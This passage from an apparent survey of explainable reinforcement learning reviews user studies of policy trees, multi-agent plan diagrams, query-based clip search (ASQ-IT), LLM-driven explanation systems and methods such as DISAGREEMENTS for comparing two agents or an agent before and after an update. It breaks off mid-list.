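### How people do with trees

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that researchers often called tree policies interpretable without testing them on people. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar (2023) compared several ways of explaining a self-driving car's actions on a highway, including trees, text and programs. Participants understood the car's decisions better with a tree but found text more usable. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports the same findings, and adds that programs often confused people with little programming experience.

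Someone who already knows one policy might prefer to read only how another differs from it. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this with a maze. Participants memorised a simple rule for a player called Alice, who moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays still if the way is blocked. They then used a decision tree to predict another player's move from a marked square. The tree was either complete, with an action at every leaf, or contrastive, with an action only where the player differed from Alice and "same as Alice" at the other leaves.

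Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with such trees.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers | Felt easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
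| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |

Readers worked faster with complete trees, found them easier, or both, whenever these trees were no larger than the contrastive ones. A likely reason is that "same as Alice" in a contrastive tree requires the reader to recall Alice's rule and then apply it. Readers were more accurate with contrastive trees only when those trees were much smaller, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

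Even the large trees in this study fitted on one screen. For a tree with hundreds of leaves, a short list of differences might save far more effort than it requires, as Narayanan and colleagues suggest. Their participants also knew the first policy thoroughly, unlike a buyer comparing two unfamiliar cars.

### Readable models of a team

People can read a model of every agent in a team and still not know how the agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (November 2025) compared a single summary of the whole team with separate policy graphs for each agent, adapted from CAPS and shown side by side. Each graph highlighted the agent's most likely order of tasks.

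The new method builds a Hasse diagram, a diagram of which tasks must come before others. It goes through each agent's recorded tasks in order, adds the agent's name to every task it worked on, and draws an arrow from each task to that agent's next one. It then removes arrows that the others already imply. Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire and then lifts a beam with robot 2, while robot 3 rescues someone elsewhere. The diagram would have an arrow from the fire task to the beam task, and the beam task would be labeled with the names of robots 1 and 2. The rescue would have no arrows because its order relative to the other tasks is unknown.

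For nine agents with seven tasks, such a diagram had 8 nodes, compared with 534 in the separate graphs. This comparison overstates the diagram's advantage, because the diagram covers only one run, while the graphs covered 100 runs, each of which produced a different diagram. Participants were therefore shown the three most frequent plans.

People answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly on average with the new summaries, up from 3.1 with separate graphs, a statistically significant improvement. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. With separate graphs, people had to work out for themselves how the agents cooperated. The highlighted sequences could also mislead them, because each agent's most likely sequence may not be part of the team's most likely plan. But the new summaries also used a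 table of who does what and a list of ordering rules, so some of the improvement may have come from this simpler layout.

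## Letting the user ask the questions

The designer of a policy summary, tree or diagram decides in advance what it will show. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, shows the moments when an agent's Q-values differ most, because its designers expected those moments to be informative. Suppose a passenger notices the car swerve when another vehicle draws alongside, and wants to know whether it always does that. The summary may contain no such moment, and the passenger cannot request one.

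Amitai and colleagues criticize most explanation methods for reinforcement-learning agents because they answer questions that researchers, rather than users, thought of. Their alternative, ASQ-IT, lets users describe a situation and then finds clips of it in the agent's recorded driving. Users can watch the clips, change the description and search again.

### How ASQ-IT finds a clip

Before anyone can search, the researchers run the agent in a simulator and store the traces. Someone who knows the environment then writes a short program, called a predicate, for each fact that users may want to mention, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another vehicle". Each predicate takes a state and returns true or false. The one for lane 1 only has to check whether the car's position across the road falls within that lane. The predicates label every frame automatically.

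The user builds a query from menus, choosing how the clip starts, how it ends, and what constraint applies in between. The highway menus allow 30,000 queries, and those for the game Frogger allow almost 11 billion.

In early trials, the researchers let people type requests freely, but requests such as "The Frog can hop away from vehicles" were too vague for a program to process. A fixed template produced clearer requests, and menus also prevented typing mistakes.

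ASQ-IT converts the user's choices into a formula of linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. Three of its terms do most of the work:

- "Eventually A" means that A is true in at least one frame.
- "Always A" means that A is true in every frame.
- "A until B" means that B becomes true at some point and A is true up to then.

Here is an invented trace of five frames. Lane 4 is the right-hand lane.

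| Frame | Lane | Behind another vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 3 | No |

"Eventually behind" is true of this trace because the car is behind another vehicle in frame 2. "Always lane 4" is false because the car has left that lane by frame 4. "Lane 4 until behind" is true because the car stays in lane 4 until it comes up behind another vehicle.

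Now suppose a user wants to see the car pull out from behind someone. The user chooses "lane 4" and "behind" for the start, "lane 3" for the end, and the constraint that "behind" changes. The formula is

lane 4 AND behind AND eventually (not behind) AND eventually (always lane 3)

The first two terms describe the first frame of the clip. The last term means that the car is always in lane 3 from some frame onwards, so the clip must end with the car in lane 3.

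The whole trace does not match, since the car is not behind anything in frame 1, but part of it does. To find that part, ASQ-IT uses automata, simple machines that read one frame at a time and keep track of how much of the formula the frames have satisfied:

1. Read forwards until some stretch ending at the current frame matches. This happens at frame 4.
2. Read backwards from there until the frames form a complete match. Frame 4 alone does not match, but frames 3 and 4 together do.
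3. Save frames 3 and 4 as a clip, and continue the search from frame 5.

This clip shows the lane change but omits frame 2, when the car was already behind the other vehicle. The backward search stops at the first match, so it finds the shortest clip that ends at that frame. Amitai and colleagues also set minimum and maximum clip lengths.

The search is fast because it reads each frame at most twice. Over ten test queries it took about 0.2 seconds on average, while building the automata took about 1.2 seconds.

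A search for clips in which the car pulls out returns only those clips, so to learn whether the car usually does this, the user must also search for clips in which it stays behind the other vehicle. One participant in the researchers' second study misunderstood this and asked for clips that ended in lane 1 as a challenge to the agent. The researchers had to explain that ASQ-IT could not show the agent trying to get there and failing. An empty result does not prove failure either, because the recordings may not include such a moment.

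### Two studies with the menus

The 2025 paper describes two user studies that Amitai and colleagues had already reported in a first version in January 2023.

The first study tested whether laypeople could understand the queries. Forty people took part, and the researchers excluded two who finished unusually quickly. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions by matching queries to videos or written descriptions. They did better than chance on every question, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint.

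Participants rated the system as effective but were neutral about its efficiency, and several wanted fewer options. They also wanted to specify speed and distance, which the menus did not include. The study showed that people can recognise the right query among four, but these questions did not test whether they can think of a useful query themselves, which is harder.

The second study asked 13 graduate students with some training in artificial intelligence to find a fault in an agent. The researchers built each faulty agent from two policies. The first drove the car normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, and then the second took over. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and the other five could look through 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips, ordered by importance.

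Students had three tasks. In the first, the second policy made the car favour the top lane, and students had to pick the trigger from four options. In the second, they suggested possible triggers after watching two videos of a car that began trying to hit other vehicles. They then tested these suggestions with their system and gave a final answer.

| Result | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right trigger from four options | 8 of 8 | Not reported |
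| Included the exact trigger in their first suggestions | 2 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

In the first task, students with ASQ-IT searched for each option in turn, and six of the eight recognised the right one as soon as they saw its clips. Students with HIGHLIGHTS could not choose which clips they saw, and mostly picked the option that had appeared most often.

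The results of the later tasks are harder to interpret. The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better suggestions, although both groups had watched the same two videos. Three of its members then replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one. One student said that watching more clips "wouldn't help me because I need to refute". In the ASQ-IT group, six students revised their suggestions, and four of them improved their score. One first thought the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, but found the trigger after making nine searches and watching 72 clips.

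Thirteen people are too few to show that ASQ-IT is better, let alone by how much. Five students gave the right final answer. If we shuffled all 13 at random between the two groups, at least four of those five would land in the larger group about 32% of the time. The improvement in scores is also less impressive than it looks, because the ASQ-IT group started lower and had more room to improve. In addition, a student who listed the right trigger among several suggestions scored 2 out of 3, but the final answer had to be a single trigger, which could score only 0, 1 or 3. The three HIGHLIGHTS students who started on 2 therefore had to go up or down.

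A small study like this can show how people work. The researchers sat with each student for about 45 minutes and asked them to think aloud, so we know that the HIGHLIGHTS users lost confidence because they could not find the clips they needed. That is good evidence of a limitation of fixed summaries. But the task suited ASQ-IT, because the researchers had made the trigger out of facts that were in its menus. Users can ask only the questions that the designer of the menus has allowed for. If the car had gone wrong above a certain speed, they could not have built the right query.

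### Asking in ordinary language

Language models can remove the menus. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system in which people type questions about an agent and receive charts with a written explanation. It divides the work among five roles, each played by a language model with its own instructions:

- The coordinator reads the question and selects an explanation tool.
- The explainer describes the tool's results in words.
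- The coder writes any new program that the tool needs.
- The evaluator checks whether that program does what the user asked.
- The debugger works out how to correct a program that fails.

The researchers tried it on an agent that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks and has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels. If an operator asks which measurements affected a pump's voltage, the coordinator selects a version of SHAP. If the operator asks about the agent's expected reward, the coordinator selects a reward decomposition, which splits that reward by type and by time. The coder rewrites the reward function to separate the types, and a simulation supplies the future rewards, so the agent does not need to have learned separate Q-values.

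The system can also test three kinds of alternative:

| Question | What the system simulates |
|---|---|
| "What if we set pump 1 to 2.5 volts?" | That voltage, for as long as the user specifies |
| "What if the agent were more conservative?" | The agent's own actions, with smaller changes |
| "What if we used a simple on-off controller?" | A new policy, which the coder writes |

The first kind overcomes a limitation of COViz, which changes only one action. A system that can hold an action for longer could show the car staying behind the lorry.

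For the second kind, the coordinator turns a word such as "conservative" into a number, α, and the tool calculates

new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

Suppose the pump is at 4 volts and the agent raises it to 6. With α = 0.3, the voltage rises to 4.6 and then to 5.02. An α above 1 exaggerates the agent's changes and represents "aggressive" behaviour. Slowing the agent's changes is a reasonable reading of "conservative", but an operator might have meant keeping the tanks well below the brim, which the formula would not test.

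The third kind lets a user compare the agent with a completely different policy. The coder has up to ten attempts to write that policy. Kim and colleagues tried ten such requests seven times each, and found that the coder needed fewer attempts and failed less often with the debugger. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error.

The researchers prepared 90 questions of five types to measure how well the coordinator selects tools. GPT-4.1 chose correctly for 97.5% of them when its instructions included a few examples, and for 96.6% without examples. The smallest model they tested scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. These models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

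### Why the choice of method remains

TalkToAgent can answer questions in ordinary language, but its coordinator still has to choose between explanation methods.

A passenger might ask, "Why did the car pull out?" A saliency map would highlight the lorry, a reward decomposition would show the gain in speed, and a simulation would show where the car would be if it had stayed in its lane. Each answers only part of the question. The coordinator has to pick one or combine several, and a passenger who sees only its selection may not realise that the others exist.

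The 97.5% figure is weak evidence about such cases, because the researchers had assigned each test question to a single type. Most errors occurred where types overlapped. For instance, "Keep the same action" could reasonably go to any of the three tools for testing alternatives.

The coordinator can also choose only from the tools it has. TalkToAgent explains particular decisions and short periods of control, and Kim and colleagues left explanations of whole policies for future work. If someone asks how the agent usually behaves, the coordinator is supposed to report that it has no suitable tool, but none of the 90 questions tested whether it would.

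More recent work outside reinforcement learning suggests that this is difficult. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, tested six language models as the front end to a program that predicts heart disease. Their 343 test messages included requests that no tool could fulfil and requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation. The best model responded correctly to 89.8% of all messages. On the 15 conflicting requests, it scored 87%, while the other five models scored between 13% and 60%. When a user forgot to say which patient they meant, some models chose patient 0 or 1 without saying so. A driving assistant that did the same might correctly explain a lane change the user hadn't asked about.

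A conversational system can still help people who would choose the wrong explanation themselves. Barbu and colleagues asked five people with healthcare backgrounds which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the chat assistant, four gave the right feature for that patient. With a dashboard that displayed several explanations side by side, all five gave the feature that mattered most across all patients, mistaking a global explanation for a local one. The chat assistant also confused one participant, who described its language model when asked to describe the model that made the predictions.

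People also need to know what to ask. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people planned a family's afternoon with the help of planning software. One group could type questions freely and the other chose from a preset list. Their average scores, 20.8 and 20.5 out of a possible 27, did not differ significantly. The group that could type found the explanations more helpful, but took 62% of its questions from suggestions on the screen. The researchers had added these because people in an earlier trial struggled to think of questions. Suggestions make the system easier to use, but they also lead users to ask questions they did not think of themselves.

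Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, also found no advantage for conversation. In their preliminary study, 42 people predicted bicycle rentals using a flawed model, and did as well with a chat assistant as with a fixed page of questions and answers. Participants made only modest use of either, so the result may reflect their interest in asking questions more than the quality of the answers.

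### Fluent answers that are wrong

A passenger who can't make sense of a chart at least knows that something is missing, but a well-written paragraph can be wrong without any such sign.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, studied how people respond to such paragraphs. Their agents, an engineer who cleared rubble and a medic who treated victims, searched a grid of 20 rooms after a disaster. Each could either deal with rubble and victims as soon as it found any or explore every room first. In some states both strategies led to the same move, so the move alone did not reveal the reason for it.

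The researchers generated explanations in two ways. In the first, they trained a decision tree to imitate the agent, then had a language model put the tree's path for the current state into words. In the second, they gave the language model examples of the agent's states and actions. They tested both on 20 ambiguous cases, ten for each agent, in which the agents were exploring first. Explanations based on the tree identified this strategy 18 times. Explanations based on examples never did, because the language model defaulted to what an agent would be expected to do in a disaster zone, such as clearing rubble or treating victims.

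Twenty-nine people then compared the two kinds of explanation. Across 81 comparisons, they showed no significant preference for the tree-based ones (p = 0.28). In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

In a separate task, participants predicted the agent's next move, and their odds of being right were at least 14 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with the others. So explanations that people liked about equally differed greatly in usefulness. Participants also could not pick out the false statements in what they read.

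People may still care about accuracy even though they showed no preference. Some of the example-based explanations were correct, and 81 judgements from 29 people may be too few to detect a moderate preference. But the study gives a strong reason not to judge explanations by asking people which they prefer.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether to approve loans, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. When people were right at first and the advice was wrong, those who received no explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those who had a dashboard of explanations and 11% for those who had a language-model assistant. People who used the assistant also had a less accurate idea of which features influenced the system's advice than those who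 used the dashboard.

The same thing could easily happen on the highway. One of the three agents in the opening example receives 8 points for every lane change. If it pulls out from behind a lorry, a language model given information only about the traffic may write that the car changed lanes to overtake. The passenger would find this convincing and expect the car to stay in its lane on an empty road, but it would keep changing lanes there.

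One way to prevent the language model from misreporting results is to withhold them from it. In the system that Barbu and colleagues built, the model selects a tool, and the program displays the tool's output in fixed wording without passing it to the model. The model can still select the wrong tool. TalkToAgent lacks this protection because its explainer interprets the charts. Kim and colleagues judged those interpretations themselves, without a user study.

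Another precaution is to test the explanation's claims. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a method that extracts rules from a written explanation and checks whether they are correct. The claim about overtaking implies that the car changes lane when a slower vehicle is ahead and otherwise stays in its lane. Searching the recordings for lane changes on an empty road would quickly show that this is false.

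## Comparing two agents, or one agent before and after an update

A buyer who is choosing between two self-driving cars could watch a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each. But the summaries may look the same even if the cars drive very differently. In this invented example, both cars are competent and the same states are important to both:

| State | Importance | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 9 | Slower | Slower |
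| Lorry merging from the right | 8 | Left | Left |
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 8 | Slower | Slower |
| Slow car ahead, left lane blocked | 7 | Slower | Slower |
| Another car cuts in | 6 | Slower | Slower |
| Slow lorry ahead, left lane free | 2 | Left | Idle |
| Right-hand lane free | 1 | Idle | Right |
| Open road | 1 | Faster | Idle |

A summary with room for five clips covers only the first five rows, where the cars act alike, so the buyer would see the same careful driving twice. But most of a journey consists of states like the last three, in which car A hurries and car B doesn't. Amitai and Amir argue that summaries of two good agents can easily miss differences like this.

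Summaries that look different can also mislead. If car A's clips come from an open road and car B's from heavy traffic, the buyer can't tell whether car A generally drives faster or just had more space, because neither summary shows what the other car would have done in the same place.

### Running two agents from the same state

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, avoids both problems by making a joint summary. It needs a resettable simulator and two agents with Q-values. One agent, the Leader, controls the run, and the other is the Disagreer:

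1. Let the Leader drive, and in every state ask the Disagreer which action it would take.
2. If the two actions differ, record a disagreement state.
3. Let the Disagreer drive from that state for h steps, and record its path.
4. Return the simulator to the disagreement state and let the Leader continue. The Leader's next h steps complete the pair of paths.
5. Carry on in this way for ten runs.
6. Swap the roles and start again.
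7. Rank the pairs and show the five most important for each choice of Leader.

Both agents always take the action with the highest Q-value, so a random choice can't create a disagreement. Amitai and Amir set h to 5 steps for the game Frogger and 10 for the highway. Each clip also includes some of the states that led up to the disagreement and shows both agents on the same screen.

The swap in step 6 matters because the Leader determines which states come up. Suppose car A drives mostly in the left lane and car B keeps right. If only car A led, the summary would show how car B handles left-lane traffic, which car B would rarely meet when driving on its own. The buyer would learn little about how the cars differ in the right lane.

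The later COViz resets the simulator in a similar way but forces only one action on a single agent. In DISAGREEMENTS, another policy chooses the actions throughout the alternative path. If that policy favours staying behind a lorry, the car can stay there for the whole clip.

### Ranking the disagreements

Two cars can disagree in far more states than anyone could watch, so the algorithm has to rank those states. In the first version of their paper, from February 2021, Amitai and Amir described a score that uses only the disagreement state, adding up how strongly each agent favours its own action over the other's. But a strong disagreement may have no lasting effect. If one car passes a lorry on the left and the other on the right, each may give the other's move a low Q-value, even though both end up in the same place in front of the lorry a few seconds later.

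For their experiments, Amitai and Amir therefore compared the states in which the two paths end. They first had to put the agents' Q-values on the same scale, since these depend on each agent's rewards. Car A's values might run from −10 to 40, for example, and car B's from 0 to 5. The published version rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1:

Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

Here min Q and max Q are the agent's lowest and highest Q-values over all observed states and actions. Values of 30 for car A and 4 for car B both become 0.8.

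This scaling is sensitive to extreme estimates. If car A had valued one unusual state at 240, its 30 would become 0.16 instead of 0.8. Most of car A's scaled values would then lie close together, and the ranking would depend mostly on car B's.

The value of a state for one agent is its highest scaled Q-value there. The algorithm adds the two agents' values together:

V(s) = V_Leader(s) + V_Disagreer(s)

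The importance of a disagreement is then

Importance = |V(end of the Leader's path) − V(end of the Disagreer's path)|

Here are three invented cases. Each sum gives the Leader's value first and the Disagreer's second:

| Case | End of Leader's path | End of Disagreer's path | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents value the Leader's end state more | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 1.2 |
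| The paths rejoin | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0 |
| Each agent values its own end state more | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0 |

The formula correctly gives a score of 0 to paths that rejoin. But it also gives 0 when each agent ends up where its own rewards are high, because the agents' opposite valuations cancel out. A fast car that passes the lorry and a cautious car that stays behind it could end up far apart and still score 0. A buyer who wants to know the cars' priorities would probably want to see a clip of this.

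The score is therefore better suited to finding places where one agent does worse than the other by both agents' estimates. The earlier score, which used only the disagreement state, would have ranked the lorry case highly, but it would also have picked out harmless disagreements about which side to overtake on.

After ranking, the algorithm removes clips that are too similar. It allows only one pair of paths to begin or end at a given state, and it leaves out pairs in which the two agents are already in the same state one step before the end. Two clips can share at most three states in Frogger and five in the highway environment.

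### When the agents' estimates are wrong

HIGHLIGHTS can miss a dangerous situation if the agent gives all its actions similar Q-values there. DISAGREEMENTS has some protection against this, because it records every state in which the two agents choose different actions, however small the gap in Q-values. But the agents' estimates determine whether the state gets into the summary.

Suppose car A stays beside a merging lorry, which is dangerous, and car B drops back. If neither car has learned about the danger, each might value both end states at 0.7. Adding the two cars' values for each state gives 1.4 in both cases, so the importance, which is the difference between the sums, is 0. If only car B has learned about the danger, it might value the place beside the lorry at 0.1 and the place behind it at 0.8. The sums would then be 0.8 and 1.5, and the importance would rise to 0.7. Comparing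 an agent with a better-informed one can therefore reveal a mistake that a separate summary would not show.

If both cars stay beside the lorry, they don't disagree, so the comparison can't include a clip of the danger. A buyer who watched only the comparison might choose the better car without learning that both are unsafe.

### Picking the better Frogger player

In their 2022 publication, Amitai and Amir report two experiments that compared DISAGREEMENTS with HIGHLIGHTS. The first used three agents that played Frogger:

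| Agent | Training games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Limited vision (notices cars less well) | 2,000 | 55,000 |
| Mid-range | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Seventy-four people watched summaries of each pair of agents and chose the better player. They received ten cents for each correct choice. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. The other group saw two DISAGREEMENTS videos, one led by each agent.

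People chose correctly significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS for all three pairs. The first version of the paper also gives effect sizes, using a measure that equals the difference in success rates when answers are either right or wrong:

| Agents compared | p-value | Difference in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | 0.000016 | 49 percentage points |
| Expert and mid-range | 0.000017 | 49 percentage points |
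| Limited vision and mid-range | 0.018 | 24 percentage points |

These are large improvements, but one unlucky clip may account for some of the difference. The HIGHLIGHTS video of the expert showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs, which several participants took as indecision. Amitai and Amir attribute the wrong answers to that clip. It appeared in both comparisons with the expert, where the gap was twice as large as in the comparison without the clip.

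This partly supports the case for DISAGREEMENTS. A viewer who sees the other agent in the same position can judge whether jumping between logs was a bad move or the best one available. But another set of HIGHLIGHTS clips might have left a smaller gap.

The 24-point difference depends on a ranking of the agents that could be wrong. Amitai and Amir calculated each agent's average score from just ten games, and the two weaker agents' averages were only 10% apart. If those two agents were ranked in the wrong order, some answers counted as correct were wrong.

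The DISAGREEMENTS group also differed from the HIGHLIGHTS group in two ways, because it saw different moments and saw both agents on one screen. A third group that watched both agents on one screen, starting from randomly chosen states, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the display alone.

Satisfaction was slightly higher in the DISAGREEMENTS group, which saw the better summaries, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17), and neither were any of the differences in confidence.

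### Describing how two cars differ

The second experiment used Amitai and Amir's three highway cars: the fast clear-lane car, the distance-keeping car and the fast right-lane car. Each of 45 participants saw both kinds of summary for two pairs of cars. For each pair, they answered two questions about which car showed more of a trait. The correct answers were based on the rewards used in training.

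The results were mixed. For the right-lane car and the distance-keeping car, people did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.014). Most of that difference came from one question. All the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car happened to show it in the right-most lane, so people could easily confuse its priorities with the right-lane car's.

People comparing the clear-lane car with the right-lane car did worse on one question with DISAGREEMENTS, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.187). In some clips, the clear-lane car had no vehicles in its lane and drove faster than the other car. Its rewards encourage this, but to viewers it seemed to give little priority to keeping its distance.

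A study with 45 people and four questions is too small to establish Amitai and Amir's conclusion that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. Finding no difference in such a small study doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, and the one clear gain depended on a coincidence in the HIGHLIGHTS clips.

Most participants found the two methods equally beneficial. Among the rest, more found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasing to watch.

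### Differences of ability and differences of preference

The Frogger experiment compared how good the agents were, and the highway experiment compared what they preferred. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of difference. Two policies differ in ability if one does the task better, and in preference if both do it well but in different ways.

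The researchers collect disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir. They then keep only those that pass three tests:

| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Both agents strongly favour their own action | Average confidence > 0.8 |
| Both agents value the disagreement state about equally | \|V_A(s) − V_B(s)\| < 0.1 |
| Each agent values its own end state about as highly as the other agent values its own | \|V_A(end of A's path) − V_B(end of B's path)\| < 0.1 |

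An agent's confidence is the largest number in the softmax of its Q-values. Softmax turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1 by calculating e^Q for each one and dividing by the total. The values V in the other two tests come from Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

In the earlier example, the fast car passes the lorry and the cautious car stays behind. Each values its own end state at 0.9, so the difference in the last test is 0. If the pair also passes the other tests, the method keeps it as a difference of preference. DISAGREEMENTS gives the same pair an importance of 0 because it adds the two agents' values for each end state.

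If the cautious car valued its own end state at only 0.4, the difference would be 0.5 and the pair would fail. The cautious car would have reached a state that is poor by its own estimate, which suggests that it lacks ability.

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the right-hand lane, where another vehicle drives at constant speed. A cautious car can slow down and merge behind this vehicle, while a fast one can speed up and merge in front. The researchers trained a cautious car with no reward for progress along the road. For each of four higher rewards for progress, they trained three more cars, two fully and one for a tenth as long.

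They compared one fully trained car at each level with the cautious car, with its fully trained twin, and with the poorly trained car. Each comparison covered 1,000 episodes:

| Reward for progress | Disagreements with cautious car | Of these, differences of preference | Disagreements with twin | Disagreements with poorly trained car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 2,691 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 2,001 |
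| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 2,006 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The method correctly found no differences in preference between twins or in comparisons with the poorly trained cars. It also found none between the cautious car and the car with a reward of 1. When the researchers checked the driving, both cars merged behind the other vehicle, while the cars with higher rewards merged in front.

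The number of disagreements alone would have been a very poor measure of how the cars differed. Twins with the same rewards and amount of training disagreed about 2,000 times or more in most comparisons. At a reward of 1, a car disagreed with its twin almost twice as often as with the cautious car.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) also found that agents with the same task can learn different policies. It approximates each policy with logical rules, then measures how much two sets of rules differ in form and in meaning. In a game with an adversary, the cooperating agents' rules differed from each other in meaning nearly as much as they differed from the adversary's. But in a warehouse task, two cooperating robots' policies became more alike as they trained.

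The confidence test of Gajcin, Nair and colleagues is flawed because softmax depends on the size of the rewards. If a car has two actions with Q-values of 3 and 2, its confidence in the first is 73%. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the Q-values become 30 and 20, and the confidence rises above 99.9%. The car drives exactly as before but now passes an 80% threshold. In the merging task, a successful merge earned 1,000 points, so even a trivial preference for one action could pass the threshold.

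The tests also rely on the agents' own value estimates. A poor driver that greatly overestimates its situation could value its end state as highly as a good driver does, and the method would then misclassify its lack of ability as a preference. This did not happen with the poorly trained cars in the experiment, but the researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and other tasks might need different ones.

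The method uses the remaining disagreements to produce a sentence about the states in which each agent tends to end up. It compares these end states feature by feature and reports only statistically significant differences. For the cautious car, the output listed features with "smaller" or "larger" beside each, including a smaller position along the road and a lower speed. A developer could work out that this car stays further back and drives more slowly, but most passengers could not. The 2021 paper has no user study to show how well people understood the output.

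### Understanding each agent without choosing better

Two user studies from 2023 suggest that people who understand each of two agents still need a special method to compare them.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) explained Pac-Man agents with counterfactual states, which are images of slightly different situations in which the agent would act differently. They sorted screenshots by the action the agent took, then trained a network to turn a screenshot from one group into one that could belong to another, while changing as little as possible. For example, if an agent avoids a short route to a pill, the network might remove a ghost from the image. The agent would then take the short route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

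The study used three agents. One earned the game's normal rewards, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. Participants saw five states for each agent. One group saw no counterfactual images, one saw images from an older method, and one saw those from the new method.

Participants first chose the objects that mattered most to each agent and could score one point per agent:

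| Group | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual images | 30 | 0.8 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| New method | 23 | 1.65 |

The new method's group did significantly better than both of the others. Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, first to score more points and then to survive longer. The groups did not differ significantly on this task. The new method did not increase satisfaction, and people who had seen no counterfactual images were significantly more satisfied than those who had seen images from the older method.

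Huber and colleagues explain that choosing between agents requires knowledge of the game as well as of the agents. In Pac-Man, an aggressive player can earn many points from blue ghosts, so the player that survives longer doesn't always score more, though people often assume it will. Someone could correctly identify which agent survives longer and then wrongly choose it to score points.

That is a good explanation for Pac-Man, but it fits the other study less well. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) used a small grid in which an agent has to shoot a dragon. One agent takes longer routes to keep its costs low, and the other chops through walls to finish quickly. Participants had to say which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. Those questions named the agents' preferences directly, so people needed little knowledge of the game to answer.

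RACCER also explains an agent with counterfactual states, but it looks for ones the agent could actually reach. It searches through sequences of actions from the current state and favours short sequences that the agent would probably choose itself. It also favours sequences that reliably lead to a state where the agent would take the other action. The researchers compared it with GANterfactual-RL and analysed answers from 121 people:

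| Task | RACCER | GANterfactual-RL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an agent's next action | 76.19% | 70.94% | 0.0185 |
| Choose the agent that suits a preference | 53.17% | 58.62% | 0.6509 |

People predicted actions better with RACCER, but were no better at choosing between the two agents. Neither group chose much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants studied the agents one after the other, so they had to remember how the first behaved while studying the second, and they never saw both act from the same state.

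Neither study included a group that saw the agents together, so they don't prove that this would have solved the problem. They do show that a test of one kind of understanding can't replace a test of another. Participants in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* had to identify an agent's goal, but someone who does this correctly may still choose the wrong agent for a particular purpose.

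### Did the update help?

An update raises the same problem with a single car. Passengers learn over time when they can rely on their car, and a new version may no longer behave as they expect. If they asked for the change, they may be tempted to assume that it worked.

Solomon and colleagues studied this situation in October 2025, with an agent that moves around a grid and collects coloured balls. A blue ball is worth 4 points and a green one 2. A red ball costs 2 points, lava costs 3, and every step costs 0.1. Participants played the game themselves and then went through five rounds with an agent:

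1. Watch the agent play on one board, which is a particular layout of balls and lava.
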